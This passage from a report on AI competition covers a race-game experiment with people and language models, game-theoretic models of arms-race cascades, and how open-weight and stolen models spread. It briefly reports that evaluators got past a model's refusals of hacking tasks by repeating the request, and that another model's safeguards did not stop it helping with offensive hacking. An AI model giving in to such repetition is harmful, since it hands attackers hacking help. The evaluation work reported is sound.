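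The table shows what two players could expect alongside what people did from the second round on. The last column gives the evolutionary prediction for the same game, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

| Maximum risk | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices by people | Predicted unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
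| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when doing so throughout would have left both players with almost nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They also preregistered hypotheses that a player's willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

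The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later. Its higher rate was barely statistically significant in a direct comparison, and was not significant once they controlled for the players' backgrounds. The groups also differed considerably in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent treatment and 23 percent of the 60 percent treatment.

The sharp fall in the last column comes from the rule that only winners suffer setbacks. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who starts safely and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and can expect about 17 units, compared with about 12 for the winner. Few people seem to have played this way. The evolutionary model fits their choices better if players respond only weakly to payoffs and often switch rules at random, but with that much noise it explains little about why people chose as they did.

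In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, a player was more likely to be unsafe if the rival had just been unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players whose first move was unsafe also tended to be unsafe later, but this link was weaker.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each additional step of a player's lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared, and players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafely again.

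None of these patterns was among the preregistered hypotheses, and they don't establish cause and effect, since each move also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others, the link with the rival's last move was less than half as strong and just missed statistical significance. Some of what looks like copying may therefore reflect that some pairs were hastier than others.

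### The race with language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues put seven language models into the same two-player game, and compared 60 sequences of play from each with 340 from people. Five of the seven were lighter versions from the GPT and Gemini families, and the others were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These are the average rates of unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
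|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, also fell in the Gemini range of 73 to 83 percent.

Most of the models were much more uniform than people. The researchers classified the sequences using eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with about half of its sequences fitting none of the patterns. Its average was close to the human average, but it showed little of the human tendency to follow the rival's last move.

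Models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent, so it responded to risk much more strongly than people did. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices in 12 to 15 percent of decisions at all three risk levels. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's previous move best predicted the next choice.

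Instructions in the prompt could override all of this. The researchers added one of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. AI agents that make such decisions for a company might therefore adopt whatever attitude to risk its instructions imply, and many copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

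Han and colleagues' theory predicts that unsafe conduct spreads more easily as competitors join. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races between three, four or five companies, with 6,120 decisions in all. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose or fell steadily with group size. This is a weak test of the theory, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs and prompt length changed with the number of companies.

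It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. The frontier models may well do better, but their rates of unsafe choices don't measure how safe they are in general.

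### What carries over to real developers

The small stakes are the most obvious limit. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. Executives with billions of dollars and their reputations at risk might think harder about the danger, or be more tempted by the prize. Players also knew the exact risk and saw every move their rival made, whereas real developers disagree about the danger and can hide their progress. The choices were labelled "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", which may have influenced both people and language models.

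A more serious problem is that the setback in the experiment was private. A player who lost the race gave up a prize but was safe from disaster, while in an AI catastrophe the loser could suffer as much as the winner. The game therefore leaves out the fear that a careless rival will harm everyone. That fear might persuade both players to hold back, or it might make a careful player hurry to finish first, as in Tan's suicide region.

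The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to rivals than of how much danger they would accept. Raising the maximum penalty from 60 to 90 percent did not change what people did, but they usually hurried more when their rival did. If real developers behave similarly, heavier penalties for a company's own accidents may do less to make it careful than credible evidence that its rivals are being careful. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing whether monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown can interrupt this copying. The most useful change to the game would be to make one player's setback also wipe out the other player's earnings.

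## How a small change can set off an arms race

People in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. If developers react the same way, one decision to race can prompt another in a cascade, and a change that directly affects a single developer may end with all of them racing.

A cascade requires racing to be a strategic complement, meaning that each actor gains more from racing when others race. In the trust dilemma from the first table of payoffs, a developer loses 1 by racing against a rival that holds back but gains 1 by racing against one that races, so one developer's switch to racing makes racing worthwhile for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gains a developer 1 whatever the rival does, so both developers race, but there is no cascade because neither races in response to the other.

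If racing is a strategic substitute, each actor gains less from it when others race. A developer that speeds up then gives its rivals a reason to slow down, so the effect of the initial change fades.

Some AI executives describe their situation as one of complements, in which each company is more willing to pause if the others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

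### A crowd with one person changed

The simplest model of a cascade comes from sociology. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

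If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as a mob and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter's warning against inferring people's wishes from what the group does also applies to AI. Even if every developer is racing, most of them may have been willing to hold back if one or two others had.

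In general, let F(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, with thresholds now measured as shares of the crowd. If a share *r* of the crowd is rioting, the share rioting at the next step is F(*r*). The riot stops growing when F(*r*) = *r*.

This rule can produce a sudden jump even when thresholds follow an ordinary bell curve. Granovetter fixed the average threshold at 25 people and varied how widely the thresholds were spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of rioters grew gradually to about 6. Just past that point, the number of rioters jumped to nearly 100, which no one could have predicted from the average alone.

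Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds, about half the crowds produce no rioters or just one, because nobody in them has a threshold of 0 or nobody has a threshold of 1. Two cities with the same population could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

The first example is extremely sensitive partly because everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds, and so more predictable. This is probably because someone who joins too early can bridge a gap like the missing threshold of 1. In an AI industry, a hasty product launch could do the same.

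### Two states that react to each other

Granovetter's rioters either join or stay out, whereas states can arm by degrees. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described two states with arms levels *x* and *y* that change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of each state's own arms holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* represent goodwill if negative and grievances if positive, and grievances push a state to arm even if neither side has weapons.

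Arms levels settle only if restraint outweighs reaction, meaning that *ab* is greater than *kl*. Suppose *a* and *b* are 1 and *k* and *l* are 0.8. If the first state adds one unit of arms, the second eventually adds 0.8, the first responds with another 0.64, and the responses shrink until they are negligible. If *k* and *l* are 1.1 instead, each response is larger than the last, and arms grow without limit.

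Close to the boundary, a small change in how strongly states react has a very large effect. With *g* and *h* at 1, each state ends up with 5 units of arms if the reaction terms are 0.8, 10 if they are 0.9, and 100 if they are 0.99. If the terms are 1 or above, both states' arms grow without limit.

Past the boundary, the amount of arms the states start with can decide the outcome, even if their attitudes stay the same. Suppose the reaction terms are 1.1 and the states feel some goodwill, with *g* and *h* at −1. If both start with 11 units of arms, the race never stops, but if both start with 9, they disarm.

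The states in Richardson's model follow a fixed rule and never consider where it leads. Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think.

### A race that almost nobody wants

Thinking ahead does not necessarily prevent a race. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other fears the same of him. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned this reasoning into a model of two states that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. One state's payoffs are:

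| | The rival does not arm | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not arm** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Arm** | µ − *c* | −*c* |

A state gains µ by being the only one to arm and loses *d* if only its rival arms. The cost of arming, *c*, can be political or moral as well as financial. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's, although both know how likely each possible cost is.

If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, arming gives it µ with probability 1 − *p* and saves it *d* with probability *p*. It therefore arms if *c* is less than µ + *p*(*d* − µ). If all rivals with costs below *x* arm, *p* is the share of possible rivals with such costs, F(*x*), and the condition becomes

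*c* < µ + F(*x*)(*d* − µ).

Suppose *d* is 1, µ is 0.01, and every cost between 0 and 0.95 is equally likely. Only about 1 percent of states have a cost below 0.01, and those states arm whatever their rivals do. All the others most prefer that neither side arms. In 98 percent of pairings, both states have that preference.

A state with a cost of 0.015 would lose 0.005 by arming against a rival that was certain not to arm. But there is about a 1 percent chance that the rival is one of the states that always arm. The state's expected loss is therefore 0.0105 if it stays unarmed and 0.0051 if it arms, so it arms. The same reasoning applies to every state with a cost below 0.0204.

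States with slightly higher costs can work this out too. They now expect a rival to arm with a probability of about 2.1 percent, so arming is worthwhile for every state with costs below 0.0313. Each round raises the cutoff further, and each increase is about 4 percent larger than the last. About 13 percent of states arm after 10 rounds, 32 percent after 20, and 61 percent after 30. In the fortieth round, the cutoff passes 0.95. Every state then arms and pays for its weapons, and none gains an advantage.

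The general requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(*c*)*d* is at least *c* for every possible cost. If it holds and µ is above zero, however small, everyone arms in the only equilibrium. If µ is zero, no state would arm unconditionally, and mutual restraint is again an equilibrium. That equilibrium is fragile, because a belief that even 1 percent of rivals will arm is enough to restart the chain.

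If costs range up to 1.05 instead of 0.95, each step in the chain is about 6 percent smaller than the last, and the chain stops when about 17 percent of states arm. Baliga and Sjöström rule this case out by assuming that arming is always the best reply to a rival that arms, but the same inequality still shows what each state does.

A gap in the range of costs can also stop the arms race. Suppose costs run up to 0.95, but no state has a cost between 0.01 and 0.021. About 1 percent of states still arm unconditionally, but the threat they pose is too small to persuade any state above the gap to arm. The effect is the same as removing the person with threshold 1 from Granovetter's crowd.

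The chain also depends on uncertainty on both sides. In the first example, if everybody knew one state's cost and it was above about 0.02, there would be an equilibrium in which that state and almost every possible rival held back. Making one side's motives clear could therefore be enough to make restraint possible.

### How talk can stop the chain

No world court can enforce an arms control treaty, so a treaty is only talk. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still help states avoid an arms race if the temptation to arm against an unarmed rival is small and few states would arm whatever their rivals did. This result isn't obvious, because every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful whatever it plans to do, and a claim that every state makes conveys nothing.

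In their equilibrium, each state announces either "Hawk" or "Dove" before deciding whether to arm. States with high arming costs and states with the lowest costs say Dove, while those in between say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, those with the lowest costs arm and those with high costs do not.

States with middling costs of arming identify themselves by saying Hawk, because they care most about matching what their rival does. Saying Hawk makes races more likely but removes any doubt about the rival's choice. A low-cost state says Dove because it wants to arm against an unarmed rival, while a high-cost state says Dove because it particularly wants to avoid a race and accepts some risk of facing an armed rival.

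Once the states in the middle have identified themselves, there is a gap in the range of costs among the states that said Dove. Fear that starts with the most aggressive states cannot spread across this gap.

For the worked example, with costs up to 0.95, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give about 72 percent of states high costs and 25 percent low costs, while the remaining 3 percent say Hawk. With talk, neither side arms in about 52 percent of pairings, whereas without it both sides always arm. The share of pairings in which neither side arms rises to about 77 percent if µ is 0.001 instead of 0.01, and approaches 100 percent as µ approaches zero.

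Peaceful states that don't arm risk facing a rival that does. With µ at 0.01, one side arms against an unarmed rival in about 36 percent of pairings. Baliga and Sjöström show that some of these mismatches are unavoidable in any equilibrium where talk prevents an otherwise certain arms race, because the most aggressive states will not reveal themselves.

In this equilibrium, a dovish statement is therefore weak evidence of the speaker's intentions. An executive who says he would pause if his competitors did may mean it, but one who plans to race would have good reason to say the same.

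### Slight uncertainty about a shared fact

The states in Baliga and Sjöström's model are unsure of each other's motives. Developers may also be unsure of a fact that affects them all, such as how much they would gain from racing. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found that when each player observes the payoffs with a small error, there can be only one equilibrium where exact knowledge would allow two.

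Suppose that racing in the trust dilemma adds θ to a developer's payoff, whatever the rival does. Racing then yields 3 + θ if the rival holds back and 2 + θ if the rival races, while restraint still yields 4 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races. If θ is above 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and if θ is below −1, restraint is better. Between these values, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria if the developers know θ exactly.

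Now suppose each developer has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. A developer whose estimate is just below 1 knows that its rival's estimate may be above 1, in which case the rival will race. If the rival holds back instead, racing is only slightly worse for the developer than holding back too, so even a modest chance that the rival will race is enough to make the developer race. Developers with slightly lower estimates then have the same worry, and the reasoning spreads downwards. The opposite reasoning spreads upwards from −1, where a developer expects that its rival may well hold back.

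The two chains meet at 0. A developer whose estimate is at the meeting point thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Racing and restraint have the same expected payoff against such a rival only at 0. Both developers therefore hold back when their estimates are below 0 and race when they are above it. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, this kind of reasoning leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors approach zero. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to choose either action.

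The selected equilibrium can be the worse one. When θ is 0.1, the developers race and get 2.1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. A rise in θ from −0.05 to 0.05 is enough to move them from restraint to racing, even though mutual restraint remains far better for both.

The prediction becomes less certain with more players and more actions. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that small errors still select a single outcome when actions are complements, but which one may depend on details of the errors that no outsider would know. Very precise public news can also bring back both equilibria, since each developer then knows what the other has seen. Still, *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* reports that experiments strongly support this way of predicting which equilibrium people will reach.

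### Reassurance that costs something

Any state can claim to be peaceful, so talk can only do so much to build trust. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how states can reassure each other with gestures that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make. In his 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, some states are greedy and others only want security, and the weapons a state acquires early on can reveal which it is. Because the model has only these two types, fear can't spread through a range of states in between. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm.

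To show that an actor is trustworthy, a gesture must lower an untrustworthy actor's payoff more than a trustworthy one's. Suppose a developer's rival will race unless the developer reassures it. A trustworthy developer, with the payoffs of the trust dilemma, would get 4 from mutual restraint instead of 2 from mutual racing, so it gains 2 by reassuring its rival. An untrustworthy developer would race once its rival held back and get 5 instead of 2, so it gains 3. If a gesture lowers both developers' payoffs by the same amount, the untrustworthy one will make it whenever the trustworthy one would.

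But if the gesture lowers the trustworthy developer's payoff by 1 and the untrustworthy one's by 3.5, only the trustworthy developer will make it, so the rival can rely on it as a sign of trustworthiness. A large donation to safety research would fail this test because it costs both about the same. Admitting an embedded evaluator might pass, because a developer keeping to an agreed pace loses some time and privacy, while one secretly racing loses the advantage of surprise.

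### A new entrant, a leak and a broken promise

A new entrant in AI development increases the number of rivals that might race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model with costs up to 1.05, about 17 percent of states arm when there are two sides. If a third side joins, and each side loses *d* when either of the others arms and gains µ only when neither does, the share that arms rises to 95 percent. The rest hold back only because arming would cost them about as much as being caught unarmed, or more.

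The effect is similarly large in Gan's model of competing laboratories. Two laboratories would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three would put in 50 percent, and four would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These are again scenario figures, and they assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same as laboratories are added.

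A large response to a new entrant does not prove that a cascade has occurred. In Gan's model, another competitor strengthens both of each laboratory's reasons to hurry, even before anyone else speeds up. Whether a laboratory also reacts to its rivals' speed depends on the prize. If all the laboratories start at equal speeds and one slows a little, the others slow too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, where *N* is the number of laboratories. This is always true with two laboratories, but the prize must be more than 3 times that value with three laboratories and more than 8 times with four. Gan sets the prize at exactly 3 times that value. An extra laboratory therefore makes the race faster but makes it less likely that the laboratories will slow down or speed up together in response to one another.

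A leaked breakthrough can lower the cost of racing by letting other developers skip part of the research. In the two-sided model, cutting every cost by about 5 percent lowers the highest possible cost from 1.05 to 1, and the share that arms rises from 17 to 100 percent. A leak can also change what all developers believe about the prize, as a rise in θ does in the global game. If developers learned from the leak that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought, θ would fall, and the same small change could lead them to hold back.

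A broken promise changes beliefs about the developer that broke it. Suppose a developer in the trust dilemma is 60 percent sure that its rival will hold back, and it needs to be only 50 percent sure to hold back itself. The rival then breaks a promise, which rivals that intend to race are four times as likely to do as those that don't. The developer's confidence falls to 27 percent, and it races. The rival may not have intended to race, but now that its competitor is racing, it has a reason to race too.

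Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* divides trust into three zones, based on how likely each firm thinks the other is to ever stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In the middle zone, both firms may stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. If a broken promise lowered trust from the middle zone to the low one, restraint would therefore no longer be possible.

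### Where the chain can break

These chains all depend on racing being a complement, meaning that one side's racing gives the other more reason to race. In a later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that actions are complements only if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise they are substitutes, so one side's aggression gives the other less reason to be aggressive. The danger of a shared disaster can also stop a chain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leading firm that faces a high enough hazard slows down even though its rival is racing.

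How much the fear of disaster restrains racing depends on which racer creates the danger. In the example where costs range up to 0.95 and everyone arms, suppose each side expects an extra loss of 0.1 from a shared disaster if both race, but not if only one does. Racing in response to a racer then saves only 0.9 instead of 1, and the chain stops at about 17 percent. If the first racer creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing, the loss of 0.1 outweighs the gain of 0.01 from racing alone, so no side would race unless it expected its rival to. The fear of disaster can therefore keep a race from starting, but it cannot end one, because a side that expects its rival to race cannot prevent the disaster by holding back, and racing is still its best reply.

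It also matters whether the change is sudden or merely steep. In the uniform example without a shared disaster, the share that arms rises without a break as the highest possible cost falls:

| Highest possible cost | Share that arms |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | 9% |
| 1.05 | 17% |
| 1.02 | 33% |
| 1.01 | 50% |
| 1.00 or less | 100% |

Risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race and arms levels in Richardson's equations also change gradually until they reach a limit. A sudden jump occurs only under particular conditions. Suppose aggressive sides are rarer, so that the share with costs below *x* is (*x*/0.95)². Everyone arming is then always an equilibrium, but there may be others in which fewer sides arm. In the one where the fewest arm, the share arming is 25 percent if µ is 0.30 and 44 percent if µ is 0.34. At 0.35, that equilibrium no longer exists and everyone arms.

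If the change is steep but gradual, some developers start racing before the rest, and others may have time to respond. A jump gives much less warning. Whether to expect a gradual change or a jump depends on how widely developers differ in their willingness to race, which nobody has measured.

Baliga and Sjöström's result also depends on governments reasoning through many steps. With costs up to 0.95, a full race takes 40 rounds in which each side considers what the other expects it to do. If every government stopped after three rounds, only about 3 percent would arm. But governments that reason less are not always more peaceful. A government that assumed an even chance that its rival would arm would arm at any cost below 0.505, and slightly more than half of all governments have costs that low. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Baliga and Sjöström note that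 extremists who oppose better relations might stir up unrest to frighten the other side's leader into arming.

A cascade can also spread without such reasoning if each actor just watches the others, as Granovetter's rioters do. Developers would then join in only after seeing a rival race, so the cascade would be slower than one in which fear spreads before anyone has acted. A developer about to follow could use the extra time to check whether the first one was really racing.

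## What changes when very many actors hold dangerous capabilities

Developers can respond to a rival's racing only if they know who their rivals are, which is realistic when there are only a few laboratories or governments. When dangerous capabilities spread widely, they also reach small groups that could never have built the systems themselves. These groups can download, steal or copy the systems, or wait until they are cheap.

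### How a capability spreads

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible, since users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

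Theft of model weights has the same effect without the developer's consent. The weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so a stolen model of that size would fit on one external hard drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways attackers could gain access to a developer's weights.

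Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, requires only ordinary access to the other model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. About 4 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion. Smaller copies lose more of the original model's ability. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

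Opinions differ on how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. The newsletter Interconnects describes the contribution as relatively small at most. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that distillation clearly contributed but is nowhere near the whole explanation.

Developers can also wait for costs to fall. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third each year. If the price of computing stays the same, training an equally capable system costs about $37 million after three years. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a sixth each year, it costs about $5 million.

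Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval for the halving time of 5 to 14 months. In the example, this gives a cost of about $44 million after three years, with a range from $7 million to $168 million. Small developers may save less than the average, because some innovations, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, help more as computing power grows. The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

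Using a model has become cheaper too. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a Mozilla estimate that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now. In AISI's tests, an attempt to break into a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

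### The lag of open-weight models

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Epoch AI reported in May that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

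For hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February 2026 on 70 narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only a model from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

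Later measurements give a similar range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several newer results, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives separate figures for two recent models.

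| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
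| Benchmark scores (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

Developers can be close behind on general benchmarks but much further behind in the most dangerous skills. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous areas of hacking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with the release ten weeks later of Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed those models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on offensive hacking. It was still the best open-weight model they had tested, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

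Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall and suspects that its benchmark scores overstate its ability. He adds that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### Why the frontier may stay concentrated

Each year it costs less to match the previous year's best model, but more to build the new best one. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that cleverness can make up for such a difference. Developers with less computing power can copy the leaders' ideas, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But the leaders can also copy ideas from them, especially from open models, and can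 keep their own strongest models away from anyone who might distil them.

The political scientist Adam Segal adds energy and capital to the barriers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he warns that if these needs keep growing and AI starts to improve itself, countries outside the leading group may never catch up. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent.

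Running the largest open models also takes more hardware than most people have. Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A newly released model may therefore spread to thousands of organisations before it reaches millions of individuals. Individuals have not had to wait long, though. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

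Having few actors at the frontier limits the danger only if the danger comes from frontier capabilities. If a certain level of capability is enough to help someone build a terrible weapon, it remains dangerous after the leading developers have moved past it.

### From five actors to five hundred

Suppose each actor has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* actors does is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 4.9 percent for five actors and 99.3 percent for 500. It passes 50 percent at 69 actors. For 500 actors to be as safe as five, each actor's chance of causing a disaster would have to be about 0.01 percent.

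Even a few actors can pose a large risk over time. If each actor has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, five actors have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one over 20 years.

The result for 500 actors depends heavily on whether their risks are independent. Suppose the technology has a 10 percent chance of being hazardous and is otherwise harmless. If it is hazardous, each actor has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each actor's overall risk is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed 10 percent. If all the actors run the same model with the same flaw, so that either all fail or none do, that chance stays at 1 percent.

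| How the risks are related | 5 actors | 500 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 10% chance that the technology is hazardous | 4.1% | 10% |
| All fail together or none do | 1% | 1% |

Dependence lowers the chance that at least one disaster happens, but the average number of disasters is still five among 500 actors in every row. This is because the disasters happen together. In the middle row, a hazardous technology would lead to about 50 disasters.

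Actors can also change each other's risk. If competition raised the risk from each of five actors from 1 to 2 percent, the total risk would rise to 9.6 percent. If one accident frightened the other actors into taking care, later accidents would become less likely, but this caution would come too late if the first accident were catastrophic.

### One mistaken actor, or one malicious one

Even careful, well-meaning actors can make this problem worse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act on behalf of all, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member judges the action's value with some error and goes ahead if it seems beneficial. The action is therefore taken if the most optimistic member favors it, and in a large group that member is likely to have badly overestimated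 its value.

Suppose releasing a model would be harmful, with a value of −1, and each actor's estimate of this value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly thinks release is beneficial about 16 percent of the time. With five independent actors, the chance that at least one releases the model is 58 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. To keep that chance at 16 percent, each of five actors would have to require an estimated benefit above about 0.8 instead of above zero, and each of 500 actors would have to require one above about 2.4.

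Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that actors in this position defer to the group, for example by discussing the decision first or following the majority's judgement. Deferring can lead to the wrong decision if the majority is wrong and a lone dissenter is right. The opposite of the curse occurs when any member can veto an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group does too little.

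Deference does not restrain actors who intend harm. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but it may one day draw a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. The discovery could not have been undone, and a few people with the means and the wish to destroy cities would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

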